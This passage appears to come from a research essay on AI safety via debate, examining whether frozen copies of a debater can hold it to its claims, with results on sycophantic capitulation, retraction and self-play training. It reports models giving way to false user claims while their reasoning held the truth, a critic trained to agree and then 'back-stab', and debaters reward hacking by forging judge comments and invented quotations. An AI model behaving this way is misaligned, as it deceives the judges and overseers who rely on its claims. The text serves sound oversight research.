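| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

Without their reasoning, the models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually rejected every candidate, including the one it named in the other branch, while the 120B version often accepted several words in Hangman. Qwen3 32B tended to reveal its illness during the game. That counts as a failure here, but in a debate, the best outcome would be for the debater to state its meaning publicly.

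A short note can work as well as the full reasoning. In one setup, the software had the model rewrite a private memory on every turn, usually in under 100 tokens. With this memory, GPT-OSS 120B passed 98% of Hangman games and 96% of illness games. Keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much text.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model working only from the public transcript can't both leave its secret open and guarantee answers that fit it. Suppose the transcript shows six blanks, and the secret could be "planet" or "puzzle". If the next guess is "a", the correct reply is "yes" for "planet" and "no" for "puzzle". The model sees the same transcript in both cases, so it gives each reply the same probability in both and can't be right for both words. But the proof applies only when the same transcript could come from two different secrets. A model that chose "planet" in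 every game could play consistently without a note, and Shkolnikov's argument doesn't rule out this kind of habit either.

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 chatbot had switched words in the middle of a game. The visible summary of its reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY", but when asked on the next turn whether the word contained an A, it reasoned from "JUNGLE" and said no. They attribute this to chat software that discards reasoning between turns, and cite documentation from OpenAI and Hugging Face that they consulted in late 2025. Providers can change what their software keeps, so the organisers of a debate would need to check their own system and save anything it discards.

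In the primes example, a snapshot copy can report that 5 was included because it has the private note "5 and 7, so two". If the organisers rebuild the copy later from the public transcript, it lacks the note and isn't strictly a snapshot copy. It may still answer fluently and confidently, and the judge can't tell from the reply that the note is missing. Comparing the copy with the live debater may not help, because the live debater may have lost the note too, and the two could agree on the wrong meaning.

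The organisers therefore have to save the whole context as soon as the debater makes a claim, before any routine deletion. A dishonest debater could try to exploit this by planting a false note, such as "when asked, say only the ice", but if the note makes the copies agree on one meaning, the opponent learns which step to attack.

### An honest claim with no settled meaning

Text, such as a public convention or a private note, fixes the meaning of some claims, and any copy that has the text can report that meaning. For other claims, no text states the meaning, but the model's weights and context reliably lead to one reading. A copy then needs the same weights and context to be sure of sharing that reading, and the evidence for it is that a large majority of copies agree even when the question is reworded. If the copies remain divided when asked in several ways and no text decides the matter,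 the claim probably had no settled meaning on that point.

Disagreement among a debater's copies shouldn't by itself count as evidence of lying. An honest debater might say that there are four primes up to 10, two of them up to 4 and two between 4 and 10. Half of its copies might then say that "between 4 and 10" includes 4, and half that it doesn't. The debater may never have settled this, and didn't need to, because 4 isn't prime and the claim is true either way. A judge who held the disagreement against the debater would be penalizing a sound argument.

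The dishonest debater who counts five primes is different because its argument fails whether or not "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The opponent therefore doesn't have to prove that the debater had one reading in mind.

The hardest case is an honest argument that is correct under only one reading. Suppose the debater says that there are three primes up to 5 and one between 5 and 10, for a total of four. The total is correct, and so is each step if the second range excludes 5. But if the debater never settled whether it does, an examiner can find a copy that includes 5 and use its reply to call the second step false. The reply shows that the wording is ambiguous. It would be fair to make the debater clarify the range, but unfair to treat the copy's choice as the debater's admission of error.

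The judge could let the debater publicly adopt one reading of the phrase, provided that the reading then applies everywhere the phrase appears and that the opponent may return to any of those steps. The honest debater would exclude 5, and its argument would hold. The same offer would not help the debater who counts five primes, because no reading makes its argument work. Without these conditions, a dishonest debater could again choose whichever meaning protects the step under attack.

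A small penalty for repairs, such as the loss of a turn, may still be justified. Without one, a debater would have little reason to write precisely, and in training it might learn to leave its wording ambiguous until somebody objected. A heavy penalty would be a mistake because the 250-character limit makes honest debaters ambiguous too. Repairs also become harder to check as a debate grows. If a phrase appears in hundreds of steps, the opponent has to find one that fails under the adopted reading before the debate ends.

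## Conversations frozen when a model gave way, then continued separately

A debater can start with a clear answer and abandon it later in the conversation. A copy frozen before the change will contradict the live debater, even though nobody disputes what the claim meant. The judge has to work out whether the debater is dodging, has learned something, or can no longer produce the answer it gave.

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) created hundreds of cases like this. They pressed language models to accept false answers to factual questions, saved each conversation at the moment the model gave way, and continued it several times from that point. They call the method Knowledge Answer Divergence.

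### From Sarajevo to Belgrade

In one case, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, correctly answered that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Sarajevo. The user insisted it was Belgrade, and the model eventually agreed. When asked again in the same conversation, it mentioned Sarajevo but didn't commit to it. In a new conversation, it answered Sarajevo with high confidence.

The questions came from a set of 1,500 drawn from four public collections. A model had to answer both the original question and a paraphrase correctly before the pressure began. Up to four user messages then pressed the same false answer by contradicting the model, claiming to be certain, insisting, and citing a trusted reference. The pressure stopped at the first reply that explicitly adopted this answer. Refusals and other mistakes didn't count as giving way. Every later question started from the same saved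 conversation, so no continuation could influence another.

Dutta and colleagues ran eight small models on their own machines, with between 1 and 9 billion weights each. They also tested six larger models, with 20 to 120 billion weights, through commercial services on a separate set of 300 questions. The temperature was zero throughout. These are the results for six of the small models:

| Model | Questions answered correctly in both wordings | Gave way | Then correct with history kept | Then correct in a fresh context |
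|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 93 | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 300 | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 199 | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 159 | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 67 | 62 | 100% | 87.1% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 174 | 90 | 83.3% | 91.1% |

Llama 3.2 3B gave way on 96% of its questions, and R1-Distill-Qwen 7B on 93%. Afterwards, with the conversation still in context, Llama rarely returned to the right answer, while R1-Distill-Qwen always did. The two models faced different sets of questions, though, because each was tested only on those it had answered correctly twice.

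R1-Distill-Qwen 7B seems to do worse in a fresh context, but this is partly due to strict grading. Three of its eight failures there were correct answers (Tyra Banks, Ulugh Beg and Venus) marked wrong because they were given in full sentences instead of as just the name.

A second run tested all eight models again, using only 300 questions that had passed a manual check. Llama 3.2 3B was correct in 28.6% of cases with the history kept and 85.7% in a fresh context. The gap is smaller than in the first run but still large. Some of the 300 questions came from a set that Dutta and colleagues had already screened for questions this model could answer, so the two runs aren't directly comparable.

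### The same final question after different histories

The conditions compared in the table differ in prompt wording as well as in whether the history was kept. With the history kept, the model was prompted to set aside the user's claims and answer "the original factual question again". In a fresh context, it was given the question again and asked for an independent answer. Some of the difference between 8.0% and 89.0% may therefore come from the wording.

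To separate the two, Dutta and colleagues edited the saved conversations and ended every version with the same words, repeating the question and telling the model to answer "from your own knowledge, disregarding any prior claims". For Llama 3.2 3B they had 46 cases, from a separate panel of questions. They did the experiment in an older run and repeated it, with partly different edits, in a corrected one.

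| What the model's context still contained | Correct, older run | Correct, corrected run |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the false answer | 7 of 46 | 16 of 46 |
| Everything, but with neutral text in place of the user's last push | 9 of 46 | not run |
| Everything except the last push and the false answer | 20 of 46 | not run |
| Only the question and the model's first, correct answer | 23 of 46 | 32 of 46 |
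| Only the question and the reply "I have noted the question." | not run | 42 of 46 |
| Nothing | 42 of 46 | 41 of 46 |

The figure 42 appears in both columns but for different conditions. The study's leading comparison, 16 against 42, comes from the corrected run, where 42 is the result for the neutral reply. In the older run, 42 is the result for removing everything, compared with 23 for removing only the pressure. Numbers from different columns aren't comparable, because the result with the full history more than doubled between the runs.

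Dutta and colleagues used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. In the corrected run, they did six tests on three models. Only the difference between 16 and 42 remained statistically significant, with an adjusted probability of about 0.0000002. The difference between 32 and 41 wasn't significant (0.112), and they didn't test 16 against 32.

The history made little difference to the other two models' answers. Qwen 3.5 4B was correct in 27 of 31 cases with everything kept and 30 of 31 with the neutral reply, while R1-0528-Qwen3 8B was correct in 30 and 33 of 34. The older run covered 126 cases from five models, and emptying the history raised the number of correct answers from 68 to 114. But Llama 3.2 3B accounted for 35 of the 46 extra correct answers, and its difference was again the only one that remained significant after correction.

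### Two claims and two possible snapshots

By the time the conversation is saved, the model has made two claims, first Sarajevo and then Belgrade, and each has its own snapshot. The Sarajevo snapshot's context contains only the question and the correct answer, so the version with the pressure removed comes closest to it. The Belgrade snapshot's context contains the whole exchange, including the pressure. Right after the model says "Belgrade", that snapshot and the live debater have the same context and are indistinguishable.

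The 2020 rule freezes a copy at the claim, which does not protect against earlier pressure. An examiner who suspects that the opponent was talked into saying "Belgrade" would learn little from a copy frozen at that claim and should question one frozen before the pressure began.

An empty history corresponds to a wiped copy. Of the 46 cases in the corrected run, the live debater was right in 16, the copy frozen at the first answer in 32, and the wiped copy in 41. The frozen copy therefore disagreed with the live debater in at least 16 cases, and the wiped copy in at least 25, so neither copy predicts the live debater well for this model. For Qwen 3.5 4B, either copy would usually give the live debater's answer.

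Oddly, the Llama model did worse with its own correct answer in view than with no history at all. This may be partly because the final instruction told it to disregard prior claims, and the only prior claim in this version was its own correct answer. Of the 46 replies in the corrected run, 32 were correct, one gave the false answer, and 13 were refusals, hedges or different mistakes. Those 13 could have occurred because the model took the instruction as a hint that its first answer was wrong. Dutta and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the drop from 41 to 32 could still be due to chance. Even so, an examiner who tells a copy to ignore what it said earlier may cause it to abandon a claim it would otherwise have repeated.

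The model may also have stuck to its false answer because that answer was still in the conversation. In the older run, replacing the user's last push with neutral text raised the score only from 7 to 9. Deleting the false answer as well raised it to 20.

Another control varied how the false claim appeared in the conversation history. Across 167 conversations with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, the models repeated the false answer 70 times when it appeared as an assertion and 13 times when it appeared as a quotation explicitly marked unverified. The quotation also came with a warning, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. But organisers could easily have the software mark every statement by an opponent as unverified in a debater's context. A snapshot copy would then need the same marks.

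### Waiting, rewording and running it again

A live debater usually faces questions some time after making a claim. Dutta and colleagues therefore inserted five neutral exchanges, such as a request to reply with the word "noted", before asking again. They did this in 47 cases where Llama 3.2 3B had given way to polite disagreement ("I may be mistaken, but could the answer be...").

| Llama 3.2 3B after polite disagreement | Asked at once | After five neutral exchanges |
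|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 24 of 47 | 33 of 47 |
| New wording | 29 of 47 | 37 of 47 |

The score in a fresh context was 39 of 47. The model seems to drift back towards the right answer even when nobody argues for it. If so, a copy frozen when the debater made the false claim would contradict the live debater once it had recovered. But in 70 other cases, where a single message had changed the model's answer, the wait raised the score for the original wording only from 1 to 4. The differences between the two wordings were not statistically significant after correction in either set.

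In individual cases, the answer can still depend on how the question is worded. Qwen 3.5 4B correctly named Tyra Banks as the creator of *The Tyra Banks Show*, then gave way and switched to Kimberly Williams-Paisley. It returned to Tyra Banks when asked the original question, but gave the false name when asked a paraphrase.

Qwen 3.5 4B adopted the false answer in 51 of 110 cases when four pushes were spread over four messages, but in only 21 when the same pushes were packed into the last message. This difference of 27.3 percentage points remained significant after correction, while the differences for the other two models didn't. So a summary of a debate can't replace the transcript when someone rebuilds a snapshot copy. The models also gave way less often under twelve other scripts for contradicting them than under the standard one, by 13 to 29 points on average.

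Replies to repeated requests were consistent within one run but not between runs. In the corrected run, Dutta and colleagues sent 276 requests three times each, and every set of three replies was identical. But Llama 3.2 1B answered only 4 of 16 opening questions correctly in that run, although it had to get all 16 right to enter the older one. The researchers hadn't kept the exact text of the older requests, but they do know that their first attempt at a rerun accidentally put the fields of the answer form in alphabetical order, which is why they ran it again. Organisers who want to question a copy a week later should save the request exactly as the software sent it, including the formatting.

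### Larger models and longer arguments

The six larger models gave way on between 4% and 22% of the questions they could answer, 87 cases in total. Afterwards they were correct in 79 of those cases with the history kept and in 75 with a fresh context. The fresh context gave them no advantage, so the large effect in Llama 3.2 3B may be weak evidence about the models that would take part in a real debate.

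The setting also differs from a debate. The pressure came from a user, and developers train chat models to be agreeable to users, whereas they would train a debater to resist its opponent. There was no judge and nothing to win. The questions were about facts, so they can't show whether a copy interprets an ambiguous claim correctly. Dutta and colleagues continued only the conversations in which a model had given way.

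Four short messages are a weak test of a strong model. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a mistaken user for up to 25 turns, reading each reply and inventing a new argument against it. Each question contained a false assumption, and a model counted as giving way only if it asserted the assumption as true without conditions.

| Model | Gave way within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
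|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These rates include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model lacked the correct answer from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 both played the user and scored the replies, which could have affected its own result. A human annotator agreed with its scoring on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

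An adaptive user resembles a debating opponent more than prewritten messages do, and was more effective. Within five turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way on 50% of questions to the adaptive user and 20% to prewritten messages. A strong model can evidently hold out for several exchanges and still end up far from its original position.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked a model for its view on a moral dilemma or on a request that raised safety concerns, had it debate a model from another company, and then asked again. GPT-5's stated view changed in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. The main results don't subtract the changes that would occur from asking twice without a debate, so the debate may account for less than these figures suggest. And since these questions have no answer key, a changed view could be an improvement.

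Geng and colleagues also had the models choose an action that implied a view. After debating, the two models changed their actions in 40.6% and 40.0% of cases. Claude 4 Sonnet thus changed its actions more often than its stated views. A copy that states the same position as the live debater may still act differently.

### Dodging, changing its mind or losing the answer

A conversation doesn't change a debater's weights, so it can't remove a fact from them. It can only create a context in which the debater no longer produces the fact. The wiped copies of Llama 3.2 3B showed that its weights could still produce most of the answers. In a separate set of 41 cases, Dutta and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the model gave to the right answer and to false alternatives. The model heavily favored the false alternatives when it gave way. It weakly favored the right answer when they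 asked again in the same conversation, and favored it almost as much as it originally had when they asked in a fresh context.

This rules out one explanation but doesn't show that the debater dodged, which would require it to have the right answer available and avoid it. Private reasoning can provide evidence of that. In one of Tang and colleagues' conversations, DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road. In its reasoning, it had called this a lie and planned a corrective note, which never appeared in the reply. When models gave way on the questions with false assumptions, their reasoning still contained the correct position in 83% of the cases examined for both DeepSeek and Gemini, and in half of those for Claude Sonnet 5. However, another language model classified these cases, and reasoning can mention a fact without relying on it. In a debate, the judge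 wouldn't see the reasoning, so the organisers would have to decide whether to inspect it.

A model can also be in a state between dodging and ignorance. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers that a model could recognise as wrong in a separate conversation. For instance, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked about her directly. They let the model continue writing after its wrong answer. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights took back 1.5% to 26% of such answers.

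Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal state whether the model was treating an answer as correct. The classifier was better at predicting whether the model would take the answer back than whether the answer was true. Pushing the internal state towards "incorrect" made the models take back more than 70% of their answers, both right and wrong. So a model that has just given an answer may treat it as true, while a copy without that answer in its context produces a reply that contradicts it. A judge comparing the two replies might wrongly suspect a lie.

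The remaining possibility is that the debater changed its mind for a good reason. An honest debater should concede when its opponent finds a real mistake. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule that can block such corrections. Whenever a model changed its answer, the software asked the question in two fresh contexts and used their answer if they agreed, or gave no answer if they disagreed. The rule reduced the number of false answers that persisted from 2 in 200 to none. On a separate set in which the user's correction was right, it also reduced the number of correct answers from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh contexts didn't include the correction. A judge who always preferred a wiped copy to the live debater would likewise discard valid corrections.

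These small models changed their answers even without evidence. In 115 cases where a model had adopted a false answer, a correct claim with no support led it to correct itself 108 times. When the user made a false claim and the prompt also included verified evidence against it, the model answered correctly only 24 times. It mostly followed whatever the user asserted, so its changes of mind looked the same whether or not they were justified.

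Organisers could check for this by giving fresh copies the opponent's evidence without the insistence around it. If most copies change their answer, the evidence may have been enough on its own. But other copies would need to receive an equally confident false claim as a control. If they accept that too, the first result means little, and the judge has to read the exchange and assess the argument.

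### Taking a claim back

A debater that has honestly changed its mind can say so, as players do in Hamblin's dialogue game with the move "No commitment A". Caponetto (2024) argues in *Actually, Scratch That!* that people can retract only their own speech acts, so anyone who retracts one admits that it was theirs. She adds that some retractions work only if the audience accepts them.

On this view, a live debater that retracts its copy's reply accepts the reply as its own. If it thinks the copy spoke for somebody else, it should disown the reply instead. Similarly, the copy can withdraw the live debater's claim only if the two are one speaker, and even then it would do so without having heard the arguments made since it was frozen.

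*Nevermind* (2024) treats a retraction as a proposal, which the other participants may reject, to return a conversation's shared assumptions to an earlier state. This suits debate well because claims depend on one another. If a debater who counted five primes up to 10 withdraws its claim that two of them lie between 5 and 10, it must also withdraw the total, which depended on that claim. If it tries to keep the total, the opponent should be able to reject the withdrawal.

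The judge can remove a claim from the debater's commitment store, but the claim stays in the debater's context. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measured how much this matters with seven open models of up to 14 billion parameters, each tested on two sets of questions. A user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdrew the claim. Shnaidman checked whether the model's probabilities returned to what they were without the argument. Withdrawing the claim restored the original behaviour in two of the 14 combinations of model and question set, replacing the argument with a neutral summary restored it in 11, and deleting the argument restored it in all 14.

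In this experiment the user withdrew the claim, but in a debate the model might withdraw it. The saved conversations also included the model's own replies under pressure, and Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't separate their influence from the user's. Still, a debater that publicly drops a claim may go on arguing as if it were true. Deleting the claim from the debater's context would prevent this, but might also remove the objection that led the debater to drop it.

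A copy frozen before the retraction will keep making the old claim, as it should. If the debater has already withdrawn that claim in public, the mismatch isn't a contradiction, and the judge should ignore it. The judge should be more suspicious of a debater that changes its answer silently and calls it a change of mind only after the examiner produces the copy. The timing doesn't prove dishonesty, since the models that Yang and Jia tested rarely volunteered a correction even when they could recognise the mistake. *Nevermind* points out that retracting takes effort and makes a speaker lose face. In a zero-sum game, a debater that retracts can also lose the debate, so a rule that punished every withdrawal would teach debaters to keep quiet about their mistakes.

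## Debaters trained against themselves: shared weights and changing weights

An insistent opponent can make a model reverse its position, and training can also teach a model to reverse if reversals win debates. In a training run that a small research team published in July 2026, a critic learned to tell the judge that a solution appeared correct and then to attack it in the last turn, which the team called back-stabbing.

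### A critic that agrees and then attacks

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training AI systems as well as questioning them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a reward, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. In self-play, one model takes both sides of the debate, and the judge's verdict determines each side's reward.

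The July run used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, as both proposer and critic. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from Meta. They debated competition mathematics problems in this order:

1. The proposer reasoned in private, then published a solution.
2. The critic reasoned in private, then published a critique.
3. The proposer published a rebuttal.
4. The critic published a final response.
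5. The judge gave a verdict on the solution.

The critic was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was correct. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems.

The proposer's solutions became more accurate during training. After the first 50 steps, though, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language regardless of their merits. When the Qwen model also served as judge, the trend was similar but slower and less extreme. The published curves come from a single random seed, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

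The team mostly blames the rules of the game. The critic had no incentive to be honest, and it always had the last word.

### What a copy of the critic might have answered

Nobody questioned a frozen copy in this run, so we can only reason about what one would have said. Suppose the solution gives 12 as the answer, and the critic has just written that it appears correct. The organisers then freeze a copy of the critic. The proposer has to question the copy during the rebuttal, because the proposer has no turn after the final attack.

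If the proposer asks the copy whether 12 is right, it will probably say yes, because its context already contains a statement that 12 is right. But this depends on what triggers the attack. If the critic has learned to attack when it sees the instructions for the final turn, the copy won't have seen that trigger. If it has learned to attack in whatever it writes second, the proposer's question could trigger the attack early. The organisers could check by asking several copies the same question in different formats, including one that resembles the final turn.

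Either reply would help an honest proposer. The proposer can hold the critic to a "yes", and an attack reveals an objection while there is still time to rebut it. Questioning a copy could therefore reduce the critic's advantage from speaking last.

How far a copy's "yes" can be trusted depends on the critic's private reasoning. If the critic wrote "this checks out", the copy's "yes" reflects the critic's assessment. If the critic wrote "agree now and attack at the end", the copy may repeat the agreement as part of that plan. If the critic wrote "step 4 is wrong, but I'll save that", the copy's "yes" is false. Only someone who can read the reasoning can tell these cases apart.

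Under the 2020 rule, the copy's reply would bind the critic, but it would add little because the critic had already agreed in public. If the judge saw both of the critic's statements, the contradiction was already visible without a copy, and the final attack still worked. A more specific question would be more useful. If the copy accepts that step 3 follows from step 2, the critic can't later reject the solution at that step without contradicting that reply.

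When a solution is wrong, though, the critic's final attack may be correct and its earlier agreement a mistake. The critic has a reason to change position if it identifies an error in a specific step, but not if it only repeats "this is inadequate" more forcefully.

### One set of weights on both sides

In the July run, the same weights produced both the claim that the answer was 12 and the claim that the solution was incorrect. If commitments belonged to the weights, they would have been contradictory in nearly every debate, even before anybody questioned a copy.

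Debaters are commonly trained against themselves. In an autumn 2023 update on its debate research, Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes the debaters as "usually" one system prompted to argue against itself. In its outline of the training program, debater A and debater B are the same model. Each is prompted to defend a different answer, and the two get opposite rewards based on the judge's scores. In that experiment, neither debater saw the other's argument, so little besides the assigned answer distinguished them.

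The weights are shared in three of the four pairs of statements below, but only some of those pairs are grounds for complaint.

| Pair of statements | Same weights? | Same role? | Does the conflict count against the critic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's solution and critic's attack | yes | no | no, disagreeing is the critic's job |
| Critic's first critique and its final response | yes | yes | yes, unless it explains what changed |
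| Snapshot copy's reply and critic's final response | yes | yes | only if the rules attribute the reply to the critic |
| Reply from an earlier checkpoint and critic's final response | no | yes | not by itself |

A debater's role comes from its context, usually from instructions at the start, so a copy whose context has been wiped may lose those instructions. The prompt in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives each debater a position to defend and instructions to attack its opponent's. The prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also forbids a debater to "concede or abandon" its assigned statement. Anyone implementing the wipe that Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest must decide whether to remove these instructions along with the earlier messages.

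If the copy keeps its debate instructions, it must say yes when asked whether its assigned statement is true. Its answer will match the live debater's, but the judge could have predicted that answer from the prompt. Without them, the copy is likely to answer as the ordinary assistant.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the ordinary assistant picks the right one 80% of the time. A wiped copy with no assigned side will contradict the debater defending the wrong answer 80% of the time and the debater defending the right one 20% of the time. A judge who starts at 50–50 and sees the copy contradict a debater should conclude there is an 80% chance that the debater is wrong. But the copy's answer is only a second opinion from the same weights, and calling it the debater's own makes it look like a confession.

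In the July run, the proposer chose its own solution instead of being assigned an answer, so it was not obliged to defend a falsehood. But the critic still had a role, which a wipe can erase. Without that role, the same weights may simply check the mathematics when asked about a solution.

### The same context at a later checkpoint

The critic learned its back-stabbing during training, so with its initial weights it would probably have treated the same solution differently. A larger experiment at Google DeepMind gives clearer evidence of this kind of change. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's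 mistakes.) The model played both Alice, who proposed a solution, and Bob, who criticised it, and training on both roles updated the shared weights.

Bob's default instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training. Alice's accuracy had risen by then, so he should have conceded more often if he was following the instructions. Kenton and colleagues also tried telling Bob to present the strongest evidence against Alice, and training led to the same adversarial, nitpicking behaviour under both sets of instructions.

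Now suppose somebody gives a correct solution and the Honest Broker instructions to an early checkpoint and a late one. The contexts are identical, but the early checkpoint will often confirm the solution and the late one will usually attack it. An examiner who showed the early checkpoint's reply as the current Bob's would be quoting a policy that Bob no longer follows. (A policy, in reinforcement learning, is whatever rule the weights implement for turning a context into an output.)

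Training also changed how Alice responded to her instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told her to give wrong answers, she did so at first, and once wrote that she was supposed to. Later she ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly. So saving a debater's instructions along with its transcript isn't enough to recreate it, because the same model with different weights can respond to the same instructions in the opposite way.

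How much a debater changes between checkpoints depends on when in training they come from. Kenton and colleagues tested each Alice and Bob against opponents from checkpoints 5% of the training run earlier and later. Alice's win rate rose with further training until about 40% of the way through, and Bob seemed to stop improving after roughly 25%. After 40%, the win rates were fairly stable. Two late checkpoints may therefore debate about equally well, but they might still explain a phrase differently.

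If training has changed a debater's weights since it made a claim, the organisers can load the saved context into either the old weights or the new ones. The old weights are better for finding out what the claim meant, because they recreate the debater that made it, while the new weights are better for predicting what the present debater would say about it. If the organisers have deleted the old weights, they can no longer exactly recreate the original debater, even with a perfect transcript.

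### Could training make the copies agree?

Someone defending the 2020 rule could reply that a debater and its copy don't need to agree at the start, because training can make them agree. The reward changes weights that every copy shares, so if a debater loses points whenever its copy contradicts it, training should make contradictions rarer. Debaters would learn to write claims that their copies can explain, for instance by defining terms or leaving clear notes.

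Kenton and colleagues' results make this plausible, since the reward was strong enough to override explicit instructions. They also found that rewards from an AI judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from an answer checker. They suggest this may be because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A habit such as "stand by what you just said" is also the same for every problem, so it might carry over just as easily.

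But a penalty for contradictions rewards any kind of agreement, including agreement on something false. Let $W$ be the share of debates the critic wins, $m$ the share in which its copy contradicts it, and $\lambda$ the penalty for a contradiction. The critic's average reward is

$$R = W - \lambda m$$

Here are three ways a critic might treat correct solutions, with invented numbers and a penalty of 0.2.

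| What the critic does | Wins | Copy contradicts it | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees throughout | 10% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Agrees, then attacks | 80% | 95% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Attacks throughout | 70% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Without the penalty, training favours back-stabbing. With any penalty above about 0.11, attacking throughout scores higher than back-stabbing. The copies then agree with the live critic 95% of the time, and the critic is wrong from the start. Honest agreement still scores lowest because the judge rarely rewards it.

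Rewarding honesty directly requires knowing which solutions are correct. Kenton and colleagues tried this by rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or refuting her, but Bob learned slowly. When they instead rewarded him for classifying solutions, with no judge to convince, he learned to do it reasonably well. The main difficulty seems to be persuading the judge, and a rule about copies doesn't remove it.

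The copy's replies could also become less informative. If training rewards the copy and the live debater for matching, both can learn to give the vaguest answer the rules allow. They can also learn a convention, such as always choosing the ordinary reading of an ambiguous phrase. If a debater had counted 5 as between 5 and 10 when it made a claim, its copies would still reliably say that 5 is excluded. Such training would make the copy good at predicting the live debater but poor at interpreting the claim.

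### The examiner learns too

The defender's reply leaves out the other player. In Kenton and colleagues' game, Alice's reward is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$. If a contradiction by Bob's copy moves 0.2 from Bob to Alice, the total reward to the shared weights is still 1. The model learns to avoid contradictions under Bob's prompt and to ask questions that provoke them under Alice's. Whether contradictions become rarer depends on which is easier to learn. A penalty that isn't added to the opponent's reward, like the one Kenton and colleagues used for exceeding the word limit, would at least not reward Alice for causing contradictions.

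If there is no equilibrium, as Barnes and Christiano worried, two strategies would keep changing in response to each other. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling, which is encouraging, but Bob had no frozen copy to coordinate with, and the worry came from the need to coordinate. They also compared only neighbouring checkpoints. A team that moves from rock to paper to scissors beats its previous strategy each time, so it seems to improve steadily, but its scissors would lose to the rock it played two changes earlier. A test with frozen copies would need to include distant checkpoints.

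Somebody also has to decide when two answers contradict each other, and if the judge does, the debaters can learn to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and he soon won almost every debate. With a deliberately weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. When Alice was trained without Bob, she learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

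Organisers who want to use a copy's replies should therefore have the software insert and label them, and never let a debater quote them. This protects against forgery, but not against a debater that persuades the judge to dismiss a real contradiction. A critic can also mislead a judge without being trained for debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that with a 120-billion-parameter critic and a 20-billion-parameter judge, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identifies) was 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.56 when it was wrong.

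For some purposes, it may not matter if the critic contradicts itself. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that they keep only Alice's first answer when they use the model. They would consider the protocol to be working if Alice's answers improved, even if Bob lied in training. The July run fits this view, since the solutions became more accurate even as the critic became less honest. The most useful copy to question would then be Alice's, because an ambiguous phrase in her solution affects the answer that people keep.

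Bob's dishonesty is tolerable only as long as Alice can still learn from the judge's verdicts. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's preliminary runs without a limit on Bob's visible text, he exploited the judge so effectively that Alice's accuracy collapsed.

### Training one side or both

If the critic didn't need training, the organisers could keep its weights fixed. There would then be no earlier checkpoints to confuse with the current one, and the critic would not learn to back-stab.

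In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether improving the critic makes the proposer more accurate. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles and imitated training with best-of-N selection, which samples many outputs and favours those that do best with the judge, without changing the weights. Across programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles, adding a critic generally improved the selected solutions. Selecting the best critiques as well produced no significant further gain.

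In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, by contrast, using a fixed outside model as the critic did no better than training Alice without a critic, and they conclude that Bob has to train alongside her. Their result isn't directly comparable with Arcadia Alignment's. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis covered only 28 questions, its debaters had no private reasoning, and its estimates were too noisy to detect small benefits from a better critic. Best-of-N selection also works on each question separately, so it can't produce a habit that spreads across questions, as back-stabbing did.

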